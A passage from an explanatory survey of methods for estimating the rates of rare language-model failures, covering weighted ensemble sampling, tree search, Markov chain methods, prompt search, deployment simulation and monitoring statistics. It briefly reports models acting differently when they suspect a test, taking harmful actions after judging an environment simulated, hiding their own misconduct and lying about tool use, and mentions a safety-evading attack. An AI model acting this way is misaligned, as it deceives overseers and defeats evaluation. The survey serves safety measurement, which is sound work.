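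| One token among 50 (average of ten events) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in that order, among 10 tokens | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| The same three words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "and", in any order, among 10 tokens | 6.6 in 1,000 | 455 | 256 | 0.007 times |

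In the first row, the total computing time fell from about 25 days on one graphics processor to 37 minutes. In the last row, plain sampling is much faster because the event is common and a proposal takes time to train. Three words in any order are harder than three in a fixed order because the proposal has to cover more ways of producing them.

The standard of accuracy is loose. If failure B happens 100 times a day, an estimate between ten and 1,000 would count as a success. Knowing the right order of magnitude would still be useful for many decisions about rare and severe failures. The gains were smaller under stricter standards, and generally smaller for Gemma-2 than for GPT-2 at the same response length.

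Yang and colleagues chose these events because they could check the answers. In about a million ordinary responses per setting, they added up the chosen token's probability at each position until the token first appeared. This gives a precise estimate even if the token never appears, so the test is much better evidence about very rare events than a comparison with 10,000 plain samples. But importance sampling is unnecessary for events that have this shortcut, and no similar shortcut exists for a judgement such as whether an answer would help someone to build a weapon.

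The token events also have an unusually good surrogate, since raising a token's probability at every position directly makes it more likely to appear. For a more complex failure, such as an AI agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step as the surrogate, such as issuing a delete command. This would waste some samples on harmless deletions, but a surrogate that favoured only one way of deleting data would be worse, because the proposal might then undersample the others.

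A small test of this idea used a proposal trained to produce the word "connect" to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error was lowest when the event required only that word. It was higher when other words could also count, and when the event required additional words besides "connect". A proposal can therefore still be useful with an imperfect surrogate, but its estimates become less accurate as the mismatch between the surrogate and the event grows.

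If somebody found a surrogate that covered the many wordings of failure B, Iterative Unalignment could provide examples of B and estimate its rate. It wouldn't help with failure C on ordinary prompts, because any C response the proposal produced there would have a weight of zero.

Both methods depend on a proposal that may have become less likely to produce some of the failures it should find. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by drawing every token from the unchanged target model and sampling more continuations of partial answers that seem likely to lead to a failure.

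## Steering the sampling effort without changing the model

Suppose a failure requires seven choices in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance. Plain sampling almost always misses one of the first two, then starts the next response from scratch. A sampler could instead pause after a few tokens, keep the responses that made the first choice, and try many continuations of each.

Chemists have a similar problem when they simulate molecules, because two proteins may drift for a long time before they bind. Huber and Kim developed weighted ensemble sampling for such simulations in 1996, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* adapts it to text.

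### Copying the promising partial answers

The method works on many partial answers to one prompt at once. They are known as walkers, and each of the N walkers starts empty with a weight of 1/N. The method then repeats four steps until the answers are complete:

1. **Extend.** The target model adds a few tokens to every walker.
2. **Group.** The method sorts the walkers into bins according to how likely they seem to end in a failure.
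3. **Copy or drop.** Each bin gets about the same number of places, and the method fills them by drawing walkers from that bin at random, in proportion to their weights. It therefore copies walkers in sparse bins and drops some from crowded ones.
4. **Reweight.** The walkers now in a bin share its total weight equally.

The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the finished answers that the judge calls bad.

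Suppose ten walkers each have a weight of 0.1. After a few tokens, one has begun to comply with a harmful request and nine have begun to refuse. Suppose also that an answer that begins to comply turns out harmful 20% of the time, and a refusal never does. With two bins that hold five walkers each, the method makes five copies of the compliant beginning, each with a weight of 0.02, and keeps five refusals, each with a weight of 0.18.

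Copying the compliant walker doesn't change its average contribution to the estimate, which was 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 before the copying and is 5 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.02 after it. Dropping refusals doesn't distort the estimate either. Each of the nine gets 5/9 of a place on average, so its average weight is still 5/9 × 0.18 = 0.1. The estimate stays unbiased however the walkers are sorted into bins, though a poor choice of bins can make it noisy.

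Copying can reduce the noise because the method tries the rare beginning several times. Without copying, the compliant walker would add either 0 or 0.1 to the estimate. With five copies, it could add 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on.

The potential gain is much larger for a failure that takes seven steps. If 2,000 walkers fill two bins, one for answers still on the path to the failure and one for the rest, the estimate has a relative error of about 25%. Plain sampling would need about 170 million responses for the same precision. But this assumes the method can identify, at every stage, which answers are still on the path.

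### How to recognise a promising beginning

The best way to sort walkers would be by v, the probability that a partial answer will end in a failure if the target model continues it. Each round of copying and dropping adds a variance of

Σ W² · V / n,

summed over the bins, where W is the bin's total weight, V is the variance of v within the bin, and n is its number of places. If all the walkers in a bin have the same v, it makes no difference which of them survive, and this variance is zero.

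Nobody knows v, so the method needs a substitute. The judge can score the unfinished text, but early on almost every answer looks harmless, including those that will go wrong later. The target model's hidden vectors may contain earlier signs of where an answer is heading, so the researchers also tried grouping walkers with similar vectors. Their hybrid version uses the vectors at first and switches to the judge's scores later. Unlike the version that uses only scores, it requires access to the model's internals.

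More bins don't necessarily help. When bins share the places equally, doubling the number of bins halves the places in each. At any one stage, doubling helps only if the finer sorting more than halves Σ W² · H, where H measures how much the chance of failure after the next extension varies within a bin.

### The toxic-story test

The main experiment used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The model continued the beginning of a story for 20 tokens, and a toxicity classifier determined whether the result was toxic. In about a million plain samples, 1.24 in 100,000 were toxic. Each run of the weighted ensemble used 14,336 walkers, and the researchers compared the spread of the estimates over repeated runs with the spread that plain sampling would have. A gain of 2 means plain sampling would need twice as many samples for the same precision.

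They also tested two methods that use a proposal, Angell and colleagues' importance sampling and the twisted sequential Monte Carlo that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, a year before RePULSe. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo trains a "twist" function to score how promising a partial answer is, and uses the scores to guide the choice of the next tokens. Both methods used 10,240 samples to build a proposal and 4,096 for the estimate. The paper reports no gains for them, so the last two gains in the table come from applying its formula to their spreads.

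| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best hybrid | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, judge's scores only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.63 |

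Only the hybrid versions matched or beat plain sampling, and the best gain was about twofold. That gain may be partly luck, because the researchers tried dozens of combinations of hidden vectors and switching points. The average estimates look accurate, but a single run of the best version was typically off by more than the rate it was meant to measure. The reference rate is also uncertain by about 28%, because it is based on only 13 toxic stories.

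The method was much better at finding toxic stories than at measuring their rate. A plain sample of 14,336 stories has a 16% chance of containing a toxic one. The best hybrid found at least one in about 97% of runs, and on average 77% of its final walkers were toxic, or about 11,000 stories per run. However, many of these stories are continuations of the same few beginnings. If a run draws too many or too few of those beginnings early on, later copying can't correct the error. The effective sample size doesn't account for this. It was about 750 for the toxic stories, which would suggest an error of about 4%, but the actual spread of the estimates was about 160% of the rate.

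An unexpected failure in a crowded bin can also distort a run. If a bin contains half the total weight but gets only a twelfth of the 14,336 places, each of its walkers represents about one response in 2,400. A single toxic story from that bin would raise the estimate to at least 34 times the reference rate.

### Larger models and wider definitions of harm

The researchers also tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, with one harmful request from each of several categories. Each run used 1,024 walkers, answers had up to 256 tokens, and the hybrid version switched to the judge's scores after 96 tokens. They repeated each test five times and took the reference rates from 10,000 plain samples:

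| Category | Reference rate | Hybrid estimate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 0.52% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 0.76% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.07% |

The hybrid's average estimates were closer to the reference rates than those of the two proposal methods. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful answers in the third category, although it had only 256 samples left after training. But the spreads imply gains over plain sampling of about 0.9, 0.6 and 5.3, so the hybrid was better only for the rarest failure, and five runs are too few to be sure of that. The hybrid also hardly increased the number of harmful answers. In the hate category, 2.3% of its finished walkers were harmful, a smaller share than in a plain sample. None of these failures is nearly as rare as failure B, so the test provides little evidence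 about failures that rare.

A clearer advantage is that the developer can reuse the finished walkers after widening the definition of harm. The judge can score the same answers again under the new definition, and the weights still give an unbiased estimate. Samples from a proposal may not allow this, because a proposal aimed at the old definition may rarely produce the newly included answers.

In one test, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 stories per 100,000. A hybrid weighted ensemble gave an average estimate of 28.5 without generating new text. The estimates from reused proposal samples were 11.3 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 12.1 for Angell and colleagues' method, both less than half the reference rate.

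The paper also shows that the squared relative error from N samples is at least (ρ²/η − 1)/N, where ρ is the newly included answers' share of the wider failure and η is the probability that the old proposal produces them. With ρ at one half, η at one in a million and 1,000 samples, the relative error is at least about 1,600%.

The test was fairly easy for the weighted ensemble because the newly included stories were milder versions of those it was already targeting. If the new definition covered an unrelated failure, such as wrong medical advice, the estimate would still be unbiased. But the bins would guide the sampling no better than random ones, and the estimate could be noisier than one from plain sampling.

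### Adding up the harmful branches

All these methods estimate a probability from random samples. Nazeri and colleagues instead search through the possible answers to a prompt and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones. The answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token.

The search keeps a list of partial answers and repeatedly extends the one with the highest score,

f(y) = (b/length(y) + Σ cos(v, a(y))) · P(y).

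Here P(y) is the probability of the partial answer y, v is a direction in the model's activations associated with harmful answers, and a(y) is the model's activations after y. The sum runs over the model's layers, and cos measures how closely a(y) aligns with v. The term with the constant b means the search can explore short answers that don't look harmful yet. The direction v comes from comparing 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from a model without safety restrictions.

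The judge checks each new partial answer. If the answer is already harmful, the search adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it. Otherwise, the search puts it back on the list. Half of the computing budget goes to this search, and the other half to following the best candidates to their most likely endings.

Suppose the model has a 1% chance of beginning to comply and, if it does, a 3% chance of giving a harmful first item. This branch has a probability of 0.03%, so the failure probability is at least that high. Finding a separate harmful branch with a probability of 0.01% would raise the total to 0.04%. Because the branches don't overlap, the total is a proven lower bound, and it can only rise as the search continues. If v is a poor guide, the search finds less, but the bound remains correct.

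However, the proof depends on the judge. The method assumes that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever text follows, which would not be true of a judge that counts an answer as harmless if it is later retracted. In most of the experiments, the judge checked for words from a short list, so the bound is on the probability that those words appear. Each bound also applies only to one temperature and to sampling from a fixed number of the model's most likely tokens.

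The experiments gave plain sampling and the tree search the same budget of 1,000 tokens. These are some of the results for models that sample from their 20 most likely tokens:

| Model and type of request | Temperature | Harmful share in plain sample | Upper limit from plain sample | Lower bound from tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, explosives | 1.0 | 0 | 5.2% | 4.1 in 10 million |
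| Llama-3.2-3B, robbery | 0.8 | 0 | 11.9% | 8.2 in 10 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explosives | 1.0 | 0 | 6.8% | 2.2 in 10 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B, robbery | 1.0 | 2.5% | 13.1% | 8.2 in a billion |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hacking | 1.0 | 10% | 23.5% | 5.7 in 10^16 |

In the first three rows, plain sampling found no harmful answers, but the tree search did. Its examples proved that such answers were possible, and a developer could use them for training. In one experiment, an improbable token was consistently among the model's ten most likely choices, and the model gave a harmful answer after it.

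The upper limits come from Clopper-Pearson intervals for the plain samples. They are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only a few dozen answers. In the first row, the true rate could be anywhere between about one in 2.4 million and one in 19, a range of more than 100,000-fold. A lower bound can also be far below the true rate, as in the last two rows. One in ten answers to the hacking request was harmful in the plain sample, but the harmful answers found by the search added up to less than a hundred-trillionth of that probability.

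A longer search would raise the lower bound but would barely lower the upper one. The search can count a whole branch as harmful as soon as the judge flags its beginning, but a branch that begins harmlessly may still end in harm. To prove that the failure is rare, the search would have to follow harmless answers to the end until they made up nearly all the probability. If a typical answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, the complete answer has a probability of about two in ten billion. A million such answers would cover only 0.02% of the total probability.

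### Rewriting one answer many times

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with a complete answer and changes it step by step. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used a version from chemistry called transition path sampling. At each step, the method cuts the current answer at a random point and has the target model rewrite everything after the cut. It then keeps either the new answer or the old one. If φ is a score that is higher for more extreme answers, and b is the strength of the bias towards them, it accepts the new answer with probability

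min(1, e^(b(φ(new) − φ(old)))).

This rule always accepts a more extreme answer. When b is 1, it accepts an answer that scores two points lower 14% of the time. After enough steps, answers appear in proportion to p(x) · e^(bφ(x)), where p is the target model. This distribution has the same form as σ in RePULSe, which needed a second model to approximate it. The chain needs no training because the rule compares only two answers at a time and never requires the sum over all possible answers. The target model's probabilities also cancel out of the comparison because that model generates the new text.

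To recover the original probabilities, the researchers ran chains with different values of b and combined them with some plain samples. Each value covers a different part of the range of scores. Where two parts overlap, the shared scores determine how the two parts' probabilities relate.

Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, with 100-token continuations of a story. One of their scores was a readability index, which estimates how old a reader must be to understand a text. Hard-to-read stories count as failures because the model is designed to write for small children. The chains generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, but reached scores whose probabilities were orders of magnitude too low for plain sampling to measure. The most extreme stories repeated a single syllable dozens of times. In the far tail, doubling the number of steps changed some estimates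 by nearly their full value, so the researchers think only the order of magnitude is likely to be right.

The method has trouble with isolated failures. Dorman and colleagues found that strongly biased chains often got stuck on a single extreme answer or in repetitive text. Almost any rewrite was less extreme, so the chain rejected it. The beginning of an answer is especially hard to change because the cut rarely falls there. When it does, the rewrite discards nearly everything that made the answer extreme.

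The failure from the previous section occurs once in a million responses, half the time as numbered instructions and half the time as a story. Suppose the two versions differ from the first token, answers have 100 tokens, and no partly harmful answers lie between the two versions. A strongly biased chain that has reached the numbered instructions can get to the story only by rewriting the whole answer, which happens about once in 100 steps. Each complete rewrite has a one in two million chance of producing the story, so the chain would need about 200 million steps on average to get from the instructions to the story. That is 100 times the number of plain samples needed to find the story.

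Running several chains could help if they started from different versions. Dorman and colleagues discarded results when separate chains differed too much, but this check would not catch chains that had all missed the story, because their results would agree. Dorman and colleagues suggest letting chains with strong and weak biases swap answers so that a stuck chain can escape, or using a model that can rewrite the middle of a text while keeping both ends.

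They also warn that a judge that only labels answers safe or unsafe can't guide a chain, and suggest using a graded score instead, such as a count of suspicious words. This could work for failure B if its many wordings share such words and the model reaches them gradually. It wouldn't work for a wrong dose in otherwise sensible medical advice, because the answer looks normal until the number appears. None of these methods can reach failure C, because they all examine one prompt at a time.

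## Estimating failures that depend on rare prompts

To find failure C, which occurs on only one prompt in a billion, the developer has to search through prompts instead of answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, calls the general problem low probability estimation. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines it for a model M, a distribution D of prompts, and a yes-or-no property h of the model's output. The task is to estimate

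Pr[h(M(c)) = 1], where c is a random prompt from D,

when this probability is too small for plain sampling. It is the same quantity as population risk. ARC studied models that always choose the top-scoring token, so each prompt either always fails or never does, and the probability is simply the share of D that consists of failing prompts.

ARC is interested in such small probabilities partly because a model may answer far more prompts in use than in training, and partly because the prompts may change, so that something very rare becomes common. An extreme case is a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only during training. ARC suggests testing for this by estimating the probability of a catastrophic action over a distribution wide enough to give every possible real prompt some probability, however small. The definition of a catastrophe would have to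 be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident.

### Searching for the prompts

In an early test, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared four methods on very small language models with one, two and four layers. The prompts were strings of independently drawn random tokens, of eight kinds, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and Spanish words. The rare event was that one specified token became the model's top choice for the next token.

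To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use at most 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The reference values are rough for the rarest tokens, which appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs.

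Two of the methods use importance sampling, with a proposal that generates prompts instead of answers. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts each position in the prompt separately. It uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token at position i would raise the score of the target token, and samples that position from

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) · e^(sᵢ(x)/T),

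where pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x, sᵢ(x) is its average effect on the target's score, and T controls how strongly the proposal favours helpful tokens. With T at 1, a token that raises the score by 3 becomes about 20 times as likely relative to one with no effect. The effects depend on the rest of the prompt, so the method alternates between drawing new prompts and updating its estimates.

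ITGIS can miss combinations, for example if the target's score is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores whole prompts:

q(c) ∝ D(c) · e^(M_t(c)/T),

where M_t(c) is the target token's score after prompt c. It samples from this distribution with a Markov chain, as Dorman and colleagues did for answers, but each step replaces one token of the prompt. The gradients suggest replacements that are likely to raise the score. Wu and Hilton adapted this step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for text that gets around a model's safety training.

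### Estimating a failure without finding it

Both of these methods give an estimate of zero unless they find at least one failing prompt. The other two avoid this through activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary prompts and calculates how often that distribution would produce a failure.

The simpler version, Gaussian Logit Difference, subtracts the highest score from the target token's score on each prompt. Suppose this difference averages −10, with a standard deviation of 2. If the differences are normally distributed, the target reaches the highest score when the difference is zero, five standard deviations above average, which happens on about three prompts in ten million. The method can estimate this probability even if the target doesn't come close to the highest score on any sampled prompt. But the estimate is very sensitive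 to the fit. If the standard deviation were 2.2 instead of 2, the probability would be almost ten times as high.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. It splits the last hidden vector, which the model uses to calculate its token scores, into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines the first part from every prompt with the second part from every other prompt. A sample of 65,536 prompts gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. Sorting the first parts avoids having to check every combination.

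Suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual on one prompt in 10,000. The sample will contain six or seven examples of each but almost certainly no prompt with both. About 43 of the artificial vectors will have both, giving an estimate of one in 100 million, which is correct if the parts are independent. But if the second part were unusual on 1% of the prompts where the first was, the true probability would be one in a million, and there would still be a 94% chance that the sample contained no failures to reveal the error.

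In the tests, both importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. ITGIS did better on the smallest models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. The ranking also varied between kinds of prompt.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. Underestimates score worse than overestimates by the same factor: an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Many estimates were zero, which would score infinity, so before scoring they adjusted each method's results using a curve fitted to the other tokens' known probabilities. A developer estimating a real rare failure would not have known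 probabilities to fit such a curve.

They still consider extrapolation promising, because finding a failing prompt can be practically impossible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the chosen output's probability, about one in 10^77. If failure C had a trigger this well hidden, no search would find it, but it might still be possible to estimate the failure's probability from the activations.

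Extrapolation could also be a new way to suppress failures. If the estimate varies smoothly with the model's parameters, a developer could train the model to lower it. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to finding failing prompts and training on them, which developers already do. But the experiments tested only estimation, and only on single tokens, which a simple filter could block.

*Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) made MHIS faster by using a quick gradient test to discard poor replacements before running the full model. This cut the running time on the one-layer model by 16.4% with similar accuracy. On GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, both versions' estimates were far from the true probabilities. Cao and colleagues suspect that the chain rarely reached a failure within the same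 limit of 65,536 runs.

### Failures that cluster on a few prompts

Failures are easier to search for if they share a recognisable feature. In 2026, Kim and colleagues ran mathematics tests using nine school problems with blanks for names and numbers, such as one about a juggler with some blue golf balls. Each problem had about 100,000 versions. To exclude accidental slips, they counted a version as a failure only if most of several answers to it were wrong.

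The failures clustered around certain numbers in the problems. In about 82% of the cases where OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got the juggling problem wrong, the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another problem, a different model made 86% of its mistakes when one of the numbers was 1.

The cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues used to choose steering settings, can exploit this. It starts by choosing every value equally often, then repeatedly moves each value's probability a tenth of the way towards its share of the failures. If 2/7 were one of ten possible fractions and always accounted for 82% of failures, its probability would rise from 10% to 17% after one round and to about 57% after ten. Importance weights then correct for the uneven choice of problems.

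In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer problems than plain sampling for an equally precise estimate. That was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, with a majority vote of 16 answers. With a vote of four answers, the gain on the same problem was only 6%, because accidental mistakes were spread across many versions of it. Most gains were between about 1.5 and 10 times. The method therefore works better for failures that recur on the same prompts, as C does, than for failures like B.

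The method still has to sample failures before it can learn where they are. If a round contains none, the probabilities stay the same. The largest runs used ten rounds of 100,000 problems, which would have a 0.1% chance of including a failure as rare as C. Kim and colleagues compared much higher failure rates, mostly from a few in 10,000 to a few in 100.

### Moving towards failure in steps

A method can start without any failures if the answers have a graded score that shows which prompts come closer to causing one. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a system called RareTrap. RareTrap only sends prompts and reads the answers, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

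RareTrap first constructs an artificial distribution of prompts:

1. It draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the embedding space of a second model, the surrogate. This is a space in which every token has a position.
3. RareTrap replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the 40 tokens into a prompt, which need not make any sense.

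The researchers looked for two kinds of failure. One was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. The other was extreme repetition, defined as a score of at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer in which only a fifth of the two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct would score 0.992. Neither test measures whether the content is dangerous.

To estimate how often these failures occur, RareTrap uses subset simulation, a method from engineering. It sends 1,000 random prompts and finds the length that the longest 10% of answers reach. It then makes small changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts, keeping only changes whose answers are still at least that long. This produces a new set of 1,000 prompts, and the process repeats with a higher threshold. The estimate is

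p = 0.1^(m−1) · n/N,

where m is the number of sets, N is the size of each set, and n is the number of answers in the last set that count as failures.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the answers in the fourth set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. This estimate used 3,700 prompts, and a plain sample of that size would contain about one such answer on average. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort had an estimated rate of 1.3%, from 1,900 prompts. In the answers that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had usually used all the tokens, so the user would have received no text.

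The lowest evaluation count highlighted in the paper, 200, comes from cases where at least 20 of the first 200 answers failed. In those cases, RareTrap reports the share of failures, as plain sampling would. Rarer events took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. Eshra and colleagues checked four sets of results against plain sampling and found good agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

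In principle, estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event would take about nine sets, or 8,200 prompts. But this works only if the answers can get worse gradually. An answer's length can increase a little at a time, but a prompt one word away from failure C's trigger may produce an ordinary answer. The thresholds would then not help guide the search toward the trigger.

### How the choice of prompts decides the answer

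RareTrap's results depend heavily on the surrogate, because each surrogate produces different prompts. These are some of the estimated probabilities of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens:

| Target model | Target as its own surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
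| OLMo-3-7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The same model, Nemotron, has a rate almost 60 times higher in one column than in the other. Eshra and colleagues describe the probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". With a shared surrogate, we can compare models fairly on the same strange prompts, but we can't tell how often their users would encounter the failure.

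Even the comparison needs care with commercial models, because safety filters can lower the estimated failure rate. The provider's filter, which a user with ordinary prompts would rarely encounter, blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If none of the blocked prompts counted as failures, the rate among the rest was about 1.2 in 1,000, nearly four times the published estimate.

The probability of failure C depends entirely on the prompt distribution. Suppose its trigger is one particular string of 40 tokens, which makes up a billionth of real traffic. If a developer tests random 40-token strings from a vocabulary of 50,000, the probability of failure is about one in 10^188. In a set of 1,000 attack prompts that includes the trigger once, the rate is one in 1,000. Each figure is correct for its own distribution. If the trigger spread on social media and grew to one in 100,000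 real prompts, a model that receives a billion prompts a day would go from one failure a day to 10,000 without any change to its parameters.

Importance weights could convert an estimate from one prompt distribution to another, but only if the developer could calculate each prompt's probability under both. Wu and Hilton could do this because they chose the probability of every token themselves. Real traffic is easy to sample, but nobody can calculate the probability that a user will type a particular paragraph.

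As a compromise, ARC suggests drawing the prompts from another generative model. A language model trained on users' messages would produce realistic prompts and give each one an exact probability. But its probabilities would probably be least reliable for the rarest prompts, such as C's trigger.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids the question of how to model users by replaying their actual conversations with the unreleased model. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and later compared them with real use. They improved the simulation after the model's release, but fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. Some of the rates per 100,000 replies were:

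| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI underestimated calculator hacking, a misuse of the browser, by a factor of 21. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its wider set of forecasts, which also covers earlier models.

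Assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model also gave a strong forecast. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where behaviour changed. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, including lying about tools, which rose threefold.

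To separate the sources of error, the researchers also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release. The change in users' prompts accounted for an error of at most about a factor of 2.5 in any category. The largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems, such as how tools responded. This is encouraging for common failures over a period of months, but it is little evidence about a new product or a prompt that hardly anyone has sent. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 system card that its estimates reflect a particular point in time because traffic drifts.

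Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of conventional tests. But when Anthropic recreated cybersecurity incidents involving its models, in every case the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the results to real use.

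The simulation is harder for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses and gave it access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and past tool responses. A third model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the imitating model lacked that information.

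Outside researchers rarely have access to such data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

None of this solves the sampling problem for rare prompts. OpenAI's limit of one case in 200,000 messages applies to measuring known failures, and new kinds of failure are harder to notice. When Williams and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's real traffic, they assumed their automated audit would recognise a new kind of failure only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 replies, they could therefore rule out only new kinds that occurred at a rate of about 2.9 in 100,000 or more. In a system that gives a billion responses a day, a failure just below that rate would occur almost 29,000 times a day.

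The study's 1.3 million conversations would have about a 0.13% chance of including failure C's trigger. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. If the developer knew that C occurred only in a type of conversation that makes up one in 10,000 prompts, 300,000 conversations of that type would give a 95% chance of finding it, compared with 3 billion from all traffic. But the developer would need to know which type to choose, and would still have to sort through 3 billion prompts to collect those 300,000.

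### Rates of severe failures in use

Developers can also monitor a model in use and count its failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports how often automated monitoring caught the model trying to hide its own misconduct. In earlier versions, it found clear cases in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and it found none in the final version.

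The cover-up rate is well below the range in which OpenAI has compared forecasts with reality. The rarest of its 20 categories occurred in 2.2 of every 100,000 replies, at least 22 times the rate of the cover-ups. The cover-ups were counted per transcript, and a transcript can contain many replies, so their rate per reply could be even lower. Forecasting a rate of one in a million to within 10% by replaying past work would take about 100 million transcripts. OpenAI used just over 54,000 internal programming tasks in a simulation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a one-in-a-million failure would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in a simulation of that size.

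An observed rate also depends on what the monitor can detect, and successful cover-ups are hard to spot. Like the simulated rates, the observed rate applies to one set of prompts, and Anthropic warns that cover-ups may be more frequent in other kinds of use.

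## Forecasting rare failures from more frequent ones

A developer can also estimate the probability of a rare failure by measuring failures where they are common enough to count, fitting a line to the measurements, and extending it to where they are too rare to count. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. These methods extrapolate failure probabilities, while activation extrapolation, described in the previous section, extrapolates a distribution of the model's activations.

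### From the riskiest prompts tested to the riskiest in use

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines how risky the riskiest prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than its developer tested. It starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the query risk for one particular behaviour. Even prompts that the model answers safely are informative, because p might be one in 1,000 for one of them and one in a million for another.

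The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure p for each of the m test prompts.
2. Convert each p into an elicitation score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A p of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, and a p of 50% gives 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. With 1,000 test prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 should reach the highest score, two in 1,000 the second highest, and so on.
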